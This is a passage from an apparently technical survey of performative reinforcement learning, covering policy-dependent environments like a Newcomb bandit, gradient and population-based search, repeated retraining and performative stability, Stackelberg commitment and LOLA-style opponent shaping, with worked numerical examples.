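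In the Newcomb bandit, an agent at p = 0.5 could compare p = 0.6 with p = 0.4. These policies earn 8 and 7, so the estimated slope is (8 − 7)/0.2 = 5, which is correct. With Chen and Huang's experimental settings, β = 0.01 and Δ = 0.001, an agent that always gets the sign of the slope right moves from 0.5 to 0.99 in 401 updates.

Comparing two policies can reveal a response that a derivative misses. Suppose again that the predictor fills the box only when p exceeds ½, so a method that follows the derivative ends up two-boxing and earns 5. A policy with p = 0.4 earns 3 and one with p = 0.6 earns 12, which gives a measured slope of 45. An agent that keeps comparing policies 0.1 above and below its current one climbs to about p = 0.6 and stays near there, because beyond that point both policies get a full box and the one that two-boxes more earns more. It earns about 12, and the most any policy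 can earn is just under 12.5. Chen and Huang's analysis assumes a smooth response, so it doesn't cover this case.

They prove that the method gets arbitrarily close to the best policy, but for a modified objective that adds λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness, to the return. The proof requires λ to be large enough, relative to how strongly the environment responds, that a quantity they call μ is not negative. Every policy at which the gradient offers no further improvement is then optimal. They describe similar conditions as standard in this literature.

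Meeting this condition lowers the reward in the Newcomb bandit. With all rewards divided by 15, so that they lie between 0 and 1 as the theorem requires, μ is λ − 3.77. At λ = 3.77, the policy that maximises the modified objective one-boxes only 52% of the time and earns 7.61 on the original scale. At λ = 0.5 it one-boxes 66% of the time and earns 8.30. Without a regulariser, the best policy earns 10. The condition is also unnecessary here, because the performative value is linear in p and gradient ascent therefore reaches its maximum.

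Their experiment comes nowhere near meeting the condition. It has 5 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, and the reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy takes it. That reward rule alone would require λ to be at least 20,000. The transitions also depend on the policy, so strongly that no λ would satisfy the condition. The method still improved steadily on both the modified and the original objective, whereas repeated retraining never left its starting policy, which chose actions with equal probability and happened to be performatively stable. This suggests that the method works more widely than the theorem guarantees, but one small simulated problem can't show how widely.

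### How many rounds a comparison takes

The experiment also avoided sampling noise, because the program calculated each policy's value from the known rules of the environment. The program needed 802,000 of these calculations for a policy with 15 free probabilities. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate each value from noisy returns.

For the Newcomb bandit, the variance of the reward in one round is 125p(1 − p), which is 30 at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.4. After 960 rounds of each policy, the difference between their average rewards has a standard error of 0.25. The true difference is 1, so the agent can be confident of its sign. Its estimate of the slope, whose true value is 5, has a standard error of 1.25. This one update took 1,920 rounds. An ordinary learner can measure its direct term of −5 with the same precision in about 64 rounds at p = 0.5, because it compares rounds in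 which it took one box with rounds in which it took two. Comparing the deployed policies takes 30 times as many rounds because they differ by only 0.2 in how often they one-box.

Closer policies take even more rounds to compare, with 0.51 and 0.49 requiring about 100,000 rounds of each for the same precision. Policies far apart take few. Always one-boxing earns exactly 10 and always two-boxing exactly 5, so one round of each is enough. But comparing only distant policies may miss a better one between them. In the bandit whose rewards fall as p moves away from ½, the policies p = 0 and p = 1 earn −25 and −24, and an agent that keeps the better of the two never finds p = 0.505, which earns 0.5025.

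In ordinary stochastic optimisation, a common way to reduce noise is to score both policies on the same random draw, so that the luck cancels out. Liu and colleagues point out that this estimator becomes biased when the draw depends on the deployed policy. In Newcomb's problem, it would mean checking what each of the two policies would earn with the same box contents. The contents then cancel out too, and the measured slope is −5, which is the direct term again.

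One-point methods deploy one perturbed policy at a time, multiply its result by the direction of the perturbation and divide by the size δ. The estimate is correct on average, but its variance grows as 1/δ². With δ = 0.1 in the Newcomb bandit, the agent divides a reward of around 7.5 by 0.1 to estimate a slope of 5, and needs about 5,500 rounds to match the precision above. Subtracting a baseline of 7.5 from every reward first brings this back to 1,920. A baseline reduces the noise in a method that already includes the response term, but it can't recover that term for REINFORCE.

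In theory, the amount of data needed also grows quickly with the desired accuracy. Chen and Huang need a number of policy evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted distance from the optimum, and each evaluation has to be accurate to within about ε². Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of evaluations by 16. If each evaluation is an average of sampled returns, it also needs 16 times as many samples, so the total number of samples grows by a factor of 256. Liu and colleagues need roughly d²/ε³ samples for d parameters, where ε is now the remaining squared gradient. Their method finds a point where the gradient is nearly zero, which may not be the best policy, but they don't assume that the objective has a single peak. They believe the extra samples needed compared with ordinary optimisation reflect a fundamental limit of such methods.

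An agent can do better if it observes more than its reward. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) use the fact that a learner sees samples from the changed environment after each deployment. The learner can combine these samples with what it knows about its objective to bound the performance of policies it has never tried. Suppose an agent that one-boxes 40% of the time finds the box full 40% of the time and earns 7. It also knows that the probability of a full box changes by at most 0.3 per unit change in p, its probability of one-boxing. If it always one-boxed, the box would be full at most 58% of the time and it would earn at most 5.8, so it can rule out that policy without deploying it. In their algorithm, the loss from experimenting depends on the complexity of the environment's response, not the complexity of the reward.

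That loss matters because the experiments happen in the real environment. The 1,920 rounds of the Newcomb comparison earned 4,800 less than always one-boxing would have. *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (2023) argues for counting the losses of everyone exposed to an inferior system during the search, as well as the quality of the final one. A lender or car maker may have to treat many people badly to estimate the slope precisely.

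### Environments that respond slowly

So far we have assumed that the environment adjusts immediately to each new policy. But drivers take time to learn about a change in a fleet's behaviour, so a learner that measures their response too early captures only part of it.

Suppose Newcomb's predictor holds a belief about how often the agent one-boxes, fills the box with that probability and, after each round, moves its belief 10% of the way towards the deployed policy. The agent tries p = 0.6 for T rounds and p = 0.4 for T rounds, and both trials start from a belief of 0.5. On average over the T rounds, the share of the full response that has arrived is

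f = 1 − (1 − 0.9^T)/(0.1T).

The agent pays the cost of one-boxing in full from the first round, so the measured slope is 10f − 5.

| Rounds per policy, T | Average share of the response, f | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5.00 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −1.51 |
| 16 | 0.49 | −0.09 |
| 17 | 0.51 | +0.10 |
| 50 | 0.80 | +3.01 |
| 100 | 0.90 | +4.00 |

With 16 rounds or fewer per trial, the comparison favours two-boxing. Repeating it doesn't help, because the error is a bias. A million trials of 10 rounds each would give a very precise estimate of −1.51. The problem is worse if the agent switches back and forth without letting the belief return to 0.5, because each trial then starts from the belief left by the previous trial. In that case, the agent needs at least 39 rounds per trial to get the right sign.

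The agent can wait before it starts measuring. After 44 rounds, less than 1% of the response remains, and a measurement from then on gives a slope of at least 4.9. *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) analyses this approach for environments that close a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each round, as the predictor does. The algorithm perturbs its decision in a random direction, holds it fixed for a whole period, takes one measurement at the end and updates. The paper shows that the bias shrinks geometrically with the length of the period, by a factor of 0.9 per round in the predictor's case. Apart from logarithmic factors, the method needs no more samples than it would if the response were immediate. The proof relies on assumptions that give the objective a single optimum.

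The agent also needs a rough estimate of how fast the environment responds. If it assumes that the predictor halves the gap each round, five rounds seem enough, since only 3% of the response should remain. At the true speed, 59% remains, and the measured slope is −0.9.

Ray and colleagues tried their algorithms in a simulation based on data from SFpark, a pilot study of street parking prices. Such prices typically change every few months, and drivers take a while to notice and adjust. Taking the drivers' response into account brought occupancy closer to its target and lowered parking rates overall. The simulation used real data, but the researchers modelled the drivers' response themselves.

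Waiting for the environment to adjust leaves the data from early rounds unused. Liu and colleagues use every round but give more weight to later ones, because the environment has had more time to adjust by then, and they make small updates to the policy as they go. The best weighting depends on the problem. Putting all the weight on the last round is the same as waiting.

### Populations of policies

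Another way to search is to test many policies and keep the better ones. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 1999) describes methods that do this with a population of typically 100 to 1,000 policies. Each policy's fitness score is usually its average return over several trials. The algorithm selects the high-scoring policies, changes them at random or combines parts of them, and tests the next generation. The paper contrasts this search among policies with methods that search for a value function. REINFORCE belongs with evolution in this classification because it also adjusts a policy directly, but in Newcomb's problem it reaches the same result as the value learners.

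The simplest algorithm in their survey represents a policy as a table with one action per state. In the Newcomb bandit, the population can contain only two policies, always one-boxing, which scores 10, and always two-boxing, which scores 5, so selection picks one-boxing. But in Death in Damascus both deterministic policies score 0, and the table can't represent the even mixture, which scores 5. If the best policy is randomised, the representation has to include randomised policies.

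*Evolution strategies* are closer to a gradient method. They add random noise to the parameters θ, measure the return of each noisy policy, and move θ in the direction of the noise vectors weighted by their returns, much as REINFORCE weights the score of each action. For the Newcomb agent with a softmax policy at θ = 0, noise of +0.405 and −0.405 gives policies with p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, which earn 8 and 7. The estimated derivative is (8 − 7)/(2 × 0.405) = 1.23, close to the true value of 1.25. The method doesn't need the policy's derivative or a model of the predictor.

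This method needs a separate environment for each noisy policy. Suppose a company tests 100 candidates in the same city at once, and people on the street can't tell them apart. In Newcomb's terms, the predictor fills every candidate's box with the same probability, the average over the whole population. All the candidates then benefit equally from one another's one-boxing, so the one that two-boxes most often earns the most. Comparing the candidates gives a slope of exactly −5, however many there are. The same problem arises in the test of careful and aggressive driving, which compares driving styles instead of whole policies. If the company tests the candidates one after another, and the predictor needs 44 rounds to adjust to each, one generation takes 4,400 rounds for adjustment alone.

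The same approach works for a finite list of policies. The learner treats each policy as a lever in a bandit and runs any standard bandit algorithm. Averaging rewards is now enough, because pulling a lever means deploying a policy, and the average reward is that policy's performative value. In the Newcomb bandit, the levers p = 0, 0.5 and 1 have average rewards of 5, 7.5 and 10. The difficulty is that there can be too many levers. With 20 states and two actions, there are more than a million deterministic policies, and bandit algorithms that treat them as unrelated have to try each one.

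Black-box search and Bellman-based learning also reach different policies when the environment alters the agent's actions in a way that depends on the agent's policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyse this setting for several common algorithms in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*.

### Value functions that take the policy as input

Methods that learn to predict expected return as a function of the whole policy, as Bell and colleagues suggested, already existed for ordinary environments. In *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020), the simplest version learns a function V(θ) whose input is all of the policy's parameters. The agent runs an episode with slightly perturbed parameters and stores them with the resulting return. It trains a neural network to predict the stored returns from the stored parameters. Then it holds the network fixed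 and changes θ in the direction that raises the predicted return, before running another episode.

Faccio and colleagues derive this method for an ordinary Markov decision process, but V(θ) doesn't depend on that assumption. Each stored return comes from the environment as it responded to the policy being evaluated. In the Newcomb bandit, the agent would store values of p with their rewards, the network would learn something close to 5 + 5p, and following its slope would lead to one-boxing. Old data stay useful because each reward is labeled with the policy that earned it, which Q-learning doesn't record. If the environment responds slowly, the labels are partly wrong because each reward also reflects earlier policies.

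Faccio and colleagues also learn action values Q(s, a, θ) with the policy as an input, and the agent's behavior can depend on which of their two gradient formulas it uses. The formula for data collected by another policy adds the derivative of Q with respect to θ to the usual score term. Standard methods usually drop this derivative because it is hard to estimate, but in the Newcomb bandit it averages 10p(1 − p), which is exactly the response term. The formula for data from the agent's own policy has only the score term, because the derivative is unnecessary there in an ordinary environment. An agent that used this formula in the Newcomb bandit would two-box.

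Giving the critic the policy as an input is therefore not enough. *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) proposes a value function that takes a description of the policy and generalises across policies. According to *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025), the practical version uses PPO's standard update, and the new critic only estimates values. An agent trained this way would have a better baseline, but its policy update would still leave out the environment's response.

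Learning V(θ) works in some ordinary tasks and fails in others. Faccio and colleagues report that it matched or beat a strong random-search method on every task they tried. On Reacher, where a simulated arm has to touch a target, all their methods failed, while a standard method that explores by varying its actions learned quickly. They suspect that searching over parameters is hard in that task. The *Functional Critics* paper describes much of the earlier work as comparatively small in scale.

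Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, tested whether more data would help. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at two metres per second, running up to 4,096 copies of the simulation at once on a single graphics card, each with a differently perturbed policy. With at least 2,048 copies, the agent solved the task and was competitive with PPO and soft actor-critic. With fewer, it struggled to reach a quarter of the maximum return. They also had to keep every parameter between −0.1 and 0.1, because otherwise the parameters kept growing and training became unstable.

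None of these studies tested V(θ) in a policy-dependent environment. The scaling result relies on giving each of thousands of simulated robots its own copy of the world, and policy-dependent environments may not allow such separate copies. For example, thousands of car policies on the same roads can't each have their own population of drivers that has adjusted to that one policy. A simulator could provide this, but only if its designer had already modelled how drivers respond.

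## Repeated retraining and the policies it settles on

Organisations that run learning systems more often use *repeated retraining* than search among deployed policies, which they rarely do. They deploy a policy, collect data while it runs, compute the best policy for the environment that produced the data, deploy that one and start again. Each round solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in a fixed environment, so any standard algorithm will do. The environment's response to the new policy doesn't affect training until the next batch of data.

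In the Newcomb bandit, one round of retraining is enough to lose a nearly optimal policy. Suppose an agent takes one box in 99% of rounds and both boxes in the rest, so that it has data on each action. The opaque box is full 99% of the time, so one-boxing averages 9.9 and two-boxing 14.9. Retraining on these data gives a policy of always two-boxing, with a predicted income of 14.9. Once the agent deploys it, the predictor leaves the box empty and the income is 5. If the agent still tries one-boxing occasionally, one-boxing earns about 0 in the next batch, so retraining returns the same policy in this round and every later one. The starting policy makes no difference, because two-boxing is the best response to every environment the predictor can create.

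### Retraining a predictive model

The theory of retraining began with models that only make predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they are about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Operators usually respond to such shifts by retraining, and Perdomo and colleagues ask when repeated retraining stops changing the model. They call a model *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment generates, so that retraining on that data returns the same model.

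In one of their examples, each person has a feature x, equal to +1 or −1, and the model predicts that an event will happen to them with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx (both values of 0.2 are chosen here for illustration), so a larger θ widens the gap in outcomes between the two groups. If the bank deploys θ = 0, the model that best fits the resulting data has θ = 0.2. Deploying that model and refitting gives 0.24, the next round gives 0.248, and the sequence approaches 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the model predicts 75% for people with x = +1, and the event happens to 75% of them.

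The model with the lowest loss after deployment has θ = ⅓. It predicts 83% for the same people, and the event happens to only 77% of them. Unlike the stable model's forecasts, its forecasts are wrong on average, but they make outcomes more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the example, each round reduces the distance to 0.25 by a factor of five. Without these conditions, retraining can cycle. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

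### Stability is ratifiability under another name

For policies, performative stability means that V(π, π) is at least V(π′, π) for every other policy π′. In a bandit, this is equivalent to ratifiability. With the environment frozen, a policy's return is a weighted average of the action values, so the return is maximal only if the policy always takes an action with the highest value.

With several states, the definitions can differ over states that the policy never reaches. Suppose a left door pays 1, and a right door leads to a room with a button worth 10. A policy always goes left, and would ignore the button if it entered the room. Going right is then worth 0, so the policy takes the best action in the only state it reaches. But it isn't stable, because a policy that goes right and presses the button earns 10. A policy is stable if it takes only the highest-valued actions in every state,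 including those it never reaches, and every stable policy takes only such actions in the states it does reach. If the value learners that Bell and colleagues study explore every state and settle, they therefore settle on the same policies as repeated retraining.

### Retraining a policy

Mandal and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* d, where d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The expected return is the sum of d(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions. Dividing d(s, a) by the sum of d over all actions in state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in that state.

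Describing policies by their occupancy measures avoids a problem with averaging the policies directly. If the left door also paid 10, "go left and ignore the button" and "go right and press it" would both be optimal. Averaging their probabilities state by state gives a policy that goes right half the time and then presses the button only half of those times, which isn't optimal. An average of optimal occupancy measures is always optimal, and the proof that a stable policy exists depends on this property.

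In each round, the learner observes the rewards r_t and transitions P_t that its last policy induced, and chooses the d that maximises

Σ d(s, a) r_t(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)²,

subject to d being achievable under P_t. The condition for this is that the visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. The penalty, whose strength is λ, favours spreading visits over many states and actions. It also keeps the solution from jumping when the environment changes slightly.

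Their convergence result requires a *sensitivity condition*: the rewards and transitions must change by at most ε_r and ε_p times the change in d. For a problem with S states, retraining then approaches a stable policy of the penalised objective at a geometric rate if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

In the Newcomb bandit, ε_r is 10 and ε_p is 0, so λ must exceed 240. For any λ of at least 5, the penalised best response one-boxes with probability ½ − 5/(2λ), whatever the predictor does, so retraining settles in one round. The agent one-boxes 25% of the time and earns 6.25 when λ = 10, and one-boxes 49% of the time and earns 7.45 when λ = 240. It earns more than the unpenalised stable policy only because the penalty pushes it towards choosing each action half the time, and the penalty would do this even if one-boxing were the wrong choice.

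In larger problems the required penalty is enormous. With 64 states and γ = 0.9, λ would have to exceed about 61 million times (2ε_r + 320ε_p). Mandal and colleagues also prove that retraining comes close to the performatively optimal return when the response is weak, but their bound on the shortfall is very loose. With 64 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds the whole range of possible returns unless the sensitivity is below roughly 5 × 10⁻¹¹, ignoring constant factors. They believe a more careful analysis would improve the bound.

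Their one-state example, in which the best policy takes the worse action a quarter of the time, shows that a stable policy can be suboptimal. The loss is only ε/8 per step, less than 1/32 because ε is below ¼. The loss can be much larger, as in the Newcomb bandit, where the only stable policy is the worst one available.

The retraining experiments used a grid world like the one that Basu and colleagues used for PePG, but with several followers who can overrule the principal, the agent that proposes actions, by majority. The followers react to the principal's policy through a softmax rule whose parameter β sets how sharply they react. With λ = 1, retraining settled when the reaction was smooth but not at β = 200. With β = 10, it settled only when λ was large enough. Taking one small gradient step per deployment, instead of optimising fully, also worked. When the principal had to learn from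 sampled trajectories, it ended up near the stable policy, and closer with more trajectories. The experiments measured the distance between successive policies and how far each was from optimal in its frozen environment, so they show when retraining settles but not how much return is lost by settling there.

### Slow, large, corrupted and shared environments

An environment that responds slowly can make a bad retraining step look good. For example, if the predictor starts out certain that the agent will one-box, and its belief moves 10% of the way towards the deployed policy after each round, an agent that switches to always two-boxing earns 15 in the first round and more than its old income of 10 in each of the first seven rounds. Its total income is higher than one-boxing would have earned through round 16, and lower from then on.

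Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model gradual change by letting each environment depend on the previous one as well as on the deployed policy. They compare retraining after every deployment with two schedules that deploy the same policy several times before retraining. One uses data only from the end of the waiting period, and the other, which they propose, combines data from several deployments. In their simulations, the proposed schedule converged significantly faster and found better solutions. Waiting lets the learner measure the settled environment accurately, but the learner still optimises as if that environment were fixed, so it still aims at a stable policy.

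*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to a standard model of very large problems, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies retraining on partly corrupted data. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) studies several learners that share an environment. In a potential game, a single function tracks how much each player gains by changing its own policy.

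### Mixtures of policies

The sensitivity condition excludes environments that react in jumps. Such environments are common because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point to schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They cite data from Wisconsin in which students' actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

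No policy is stable against the predictor who sets a trap at whichever of two doors the agent is more likely to use. Each retraining sends the agent to the other door, the predictor moves the trap there, and the agent walks into it every time.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the learner draw a model at random from a mixture before each deployment, with the environment responding to the model drawn. A mixture is stable if no fixed model would have done better on average across the environments the mixture creates. Suppose escaping the trap is worth 1, and the agent draws with equal probability between a policy that goes left 51% of the time and one that goes left 49% of the time. Each policy escapes 49% of the time in the environment it creates. Each door is safe in half of these environments, so any fixed policy would escape 50% of the time on average. The mixture is therefore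 within 0.01 of being stable, and percentages closer to 50 would bring it closer.

Standard algorithms find such mixtures. The *regret* of a learner is how much better the best fixed choice would have done over the same sequence of environments. For many algorithms, including gradient descent on convex losses, regret per round is guaranteed to shrink to zero. An equal mixture of all the models the algorithm has deployed is then nearly stable, because regret and stability are both measured by comparing the deployed models with the best fixed model on the environments those deployments produced. Farina and Perdomo prove this for any response of the environment, however abrupt. But finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable even when one exists.

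This notion of regret compares the learner's earnings with what a fixed choice would have earned in the environments that the learner's own policies created. Once an agent in the Newcomb bandit has settled on two-boxing, it earns 5 in an environment where one-boxing would have earned 0. It therefore has no regret, although deploying one-boxing would have earned 10. If the agent instead draws its probability of one-boxing from a distribution with mean m, it earns 5 + 5m on average, while always two-boxing would have earned 5 + 10m in the same environments. The difference, 5m, is zero only when m = 0, so always two-boxing is the only stable choice.

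### Local and global stability

In reinforcement learning, even mixtures do not always achieve stability. Mandal, who studies mixtures without the sensitivity condition, separates two versions of stability. Let π be a policy drawn from the mixture and π′ a fixed alternative. In the frozen environment M(π), the amount that π′ would gain over π is

1/(1 − γ) × Σ d^π′(s) Σ π′(a | s) A_π(s, a),

where the outer sum is over states, the inner sum over actions, and A_π is the advantage. The weight d^π′(s) is the share of discounted time that π′ would spend in state s. A mixture is *globally stable* if no π′ has a positive average gain. *Local stability* replaces d^π′(s) with d^π(s), the time that the deployed policy spends there. The policy that goes left and would ignore the button is locally stable, because the room has zero weight. Ignoring discounting, its global gap, meaning the largest possible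 gain, is 9.

The derivative of V(π′, π) with respect to π′(a | s), evaluated at π′ = π, is d^π(s) Q_π(s, a)/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by π′(a | s) − π(a | s) and summing over states and actions gives the local gain. A single policy is therefore locally stable if and only if no small change to its probabilities raises its return in the frozen environment to first order, which means the direct term offers no further improvement. In the Newcomb bandit the local gap is 5p, which is zero only for the policy that always two-boxes.

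Mandal proves that a simple algorithm reaches local stability whatever the environment does. In each state, it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η w Q) and rescales. Here η is a step size, w is the share of time the deployed policy spends in the state, and Q is the action value. After T deployments with A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the equal mixture of the deployed policies has a local gap of at most

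1/(1 − γ)² × √(S ln A / 2T).

With 64 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, only after about 440,000 deployments. The version that learns from samples also has to start trajectories from chosen states and actions while the environment keeps responding to the deployed policy. That is easy in a simulator, but a car maker can't restart traffic from a chosen arrangement of vehicles.

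Global stability can be impossible. Mandal's counterexample, found with the help of the AI model Fable 5, is a chain of stages that the agent has to survive. There are two possible environments, and the agent always faces the one in which its deployed policy does worse. The two-door example is a chain with one stage. With two pairs of doors in a row, the traps are either behind both left doors or behind both right doors. If the agent goes left with probability y₁ at the first pair and y₂ at the second, it escapes with probability y₁y₂ in one environment and (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) in the other. The product of these two numbers is at most 1/16, so the smaller one, which is the agent's chance of escaping, is at most ¼ under any policy.

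Always going left is certain to escape when the traps are on the right, and always going right is certain to escape when they are on the left. Across the environments that any mixture creates, the escape rates of these two policies add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or higher. The global gap of every mixture is therefore at least ¼.

Local stability is easy to reach in the same environment. Always going right is locally stable, although it leads the agent into the first trap every time. Changing only the first choice leads the agent to the second trap, and changing only the second has no effect because the agent never reaches the second pair of doors. The agent must change both choices to improve its return. A policy can therefore be locally stable and still have the worst possible return, even in its own frozen environment.

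Mandal recovers approximate global stability by assuming that every policy's transition probabilities stay within a distance ε_P of some reference. The transition probabilities can still jump within that range, and the rewards can depend on the policy in any way. The algorithm is the same except that it leaves out the weight w.

| Target | Assumption | Largest gap after T deployments | What remains as T grows |
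|---|---|---|---|
| Local stability | None | √(S ln A / 2T)/(1 − γ)² | 0 |
| Global stability | Transitions stay within ε_P of a reference | √(ln A / 2T)/(1 − γ)² + γε_P/(1 − γ)³ | γε_P/(1 − γ)³ |

With γ = 0.9, the remaining floor is 900ε_P. The largest possible return is 10, so the guarantee is informative only if ε_P is below about 0.011. In a bandit, γ is 0, so the floor disappears and the two kinds of stability coincide.

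Mandal calls a minimum gap proportional to ε_P unavoidable, but the proof covers only learners with limited data. It uses a problem with K actions, one of which is unusual. That action succeeds slightly more often than the others when the policy takes it less than half the time, and slightly less often otherwise. With K/(24ε_P²) trajectories or fewer, no algorithm can guarantee an expected gap smaller than γε_P/(8(1 − γ)). For 20 actions and ε_P = 0.1, the limit is 83 trajectories. A learner with more data could identify the unusual action and mix a policy that takes it 50% of the time with one that takes it 49% of the time, and this mixture is almost stable. The gap in the survival chain remains with any amount of data, but for small ε_P it shrinks with the square of ε_P.

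### Whether to aim for stability or optimality

The strongest practical argument for stability is that the operator can reach it using only data they already have. In the Newcomb bandit, measuring the full slope took 30 times as many rounds as measuring the direct term. The operator can also stop redeploying once retraining settles, and Farina and Perdomo value stability because it prevents a runaway cycle of corrections. Optimal policies are harder to find even with perfect information. Perdomo and colleagues show that the loss after deployment can be non-convex even when the loss on fixed data is convex, so following the slope of the loss after deployment can lead to a poor solution.

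A stable policy is also nearly optimal when the environment's response matters little. Let π* be a performatively optimal policy and π_S a stable one. Since π_S is the best policy in its own environment, V(π_S, π_S) is at least V(π*, π_S). The stable policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at most

V(π*, π*) − V(π*, π_S),

which is how much better the optimal policy does in its own environment than in the stable policy's. If the response can change a policy's return by no more than 0.1, a stable policy is within 0.1 of the best. In the Newcomb bandit this limit is 10 and the actual shortfall is 5. Against a less accurate predictor the shortfall is smaller, and at 75% accuracy or below the stable policy is itself optimal.

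This protection disappears when the environment responds strongly to the policy. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue for directly optimising the loss after deployment, because stable models can be far from the best. They identify conditions under which that loss is convex and therefore easier to minimise. Chen and Huang object that retraining does not make full use of how the environment depends on the policy. Accurate forecasts can justify choosing a stable model, but not a stable policy. A bank may have good reason to prefer a model whose 75% forecasts come true 75% of the time, even if its loss is slightly higher. An agent that takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem makes no forecasts, so it has no such accuracy to make up for its lower earnings.

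An agent that finds the optimal policy has to stop retraining in the ordinary way to keep it. If an agent one-boxes in 99% of rounds, its data correctly show that two-boxing earns 5 more, and one round of retraining on those data would cut its income from 9.95 to 5.

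## Environments made of other learning agents

Drivers save time by cutting off a timid car. When an environment responds because other agents are pursuing their own payoffs, a learner that knows those payoffs can sometimes work out the response without deploying a policy. In the simplest case, one agent moves first and another replies.

### The value of commitment

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to a policy. Another, the follower, sees it and chooses the response that maximizes its own payoff. Bell and colleagues suggest a car maker as the leader and human drivers as the followers. In the game below, the leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

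| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Lower | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The upper row gives the leader 1 more than the lower row in both columns, so a learner that compares actions settles on the upper row. The follower then goes left, and the leader earns 2. If the leader commits to the lower row instead, the follower does better by going right, and the leader earns 3.

Let p be the probability of the lower row. The follower expects 1 − p from going left and p from going right, so the leader earns 2 − p when p is below ½ and 4 − p when it is above. At exactly ½ the follower is indifferent, and the leader earns 3.5 if the follower goes right and 1.5 if it goes left. The usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, breaks ties in the leader's favour, as *Pure or Unstable* (2026) explains. Without that convention there is no best policy, because the leader earns 3.49 at p =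 0.51, 3.499 at p = 0.501, and more still as p gets closer to ½ from above.

A policy this close to ½ is fragile if the follower has to estimate p. Suppose the follower watches 100 rounds, plays its best response to the frequencies it saw and breaks ties by coin toss. At p = 0.51 it mistakenly goes left about 42% of the time, and the leader earns only about 2.65 on average. At p = 0.6 it rarely makes this mistake, and the leader earns about 3.36.

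*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) states that the model requires a leader that cannot go back on its commitment and a follower that sees the commitment before moving. A learner that keeps learning breaks the first requirement. Once the follower goes right, the leader gets 4 from the upper row and 3 from the lower, so one round of ordinary retraining undoes the commitment. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) notes that with two or more followers, the leader can sometimes do better still by committing to a joint distribution over everyone's actions that the followers have no incentive to depart from.

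Such a follower is a much narrower kind of environment than the ones Bell and colleagues study, which may react in any way. The leader can calculate the follower's reply from the follower's payoffs. These are linear in p, so a column that is the best reply at both p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 is also a best reply everywhere in between. A crowd of drivers need not follow this rule. The calculation also fails if the follower doesn't behave as assumed. For example, if the follower goes left out of habit, the leader earns 1 by committing to the lower row but would have earned 2 with the upper row.

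Game theorists long ago encountered some of the same difficulties as value learners when they studied *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the average of the others' past moves. Bell and colleagues cite results showing that when fictitious play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. It converges in two-player zero-sum games, but not in all games. In the game above, it leads to the upper row and the left column.

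Even a leader that follows the full gradient can miss the value of commitment here. The follower's reply jumps at p = ½, like that of a predictor that fills the box only when p exceeds ½, so a leader that starts below ½ moves to the upper row. A follower whose reply changes more gradually is easier to learn about. Suppose it goes right with probability r = 1/(1 + e^(−10(2p − 1))). The leader then earns 2 − p + 2r, whose slope in p is −1 + 40r(1 − r). This slope is positive for p between about 0.32 and 0.68. A leader that starts at p = 0.5 and follows the full gradient reaches about 0.68, where it earns 3.27. A leader that starts below about 0.32 still moves to the upper row, where it earns 2.

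### Differentiating through another learner's update

Real followers often learn their replies gradually. *Opponent shaping* means choosing one's own policy for its effect on how others learn, where an "opponent" is any other player, including one with partly shared interests. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA.

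Let θ₁ be the agent's parameters and θ₂ the opponent's, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. LOLA treats the opponent as a *naive learner*, which takes a gradient step of size η on its own return as if the agent's policy were fixed. The opponent's next parameters are then a function of the agent's:

U(θ₁) = θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

The agent maximises V₁(θ₁, U(θ₁)), its return after the opponent has updated. By the chain rule, and to first order in η, the derivative is

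∇₁V₁ + η(∇₁∇₂V₂)(∇₂V₁).

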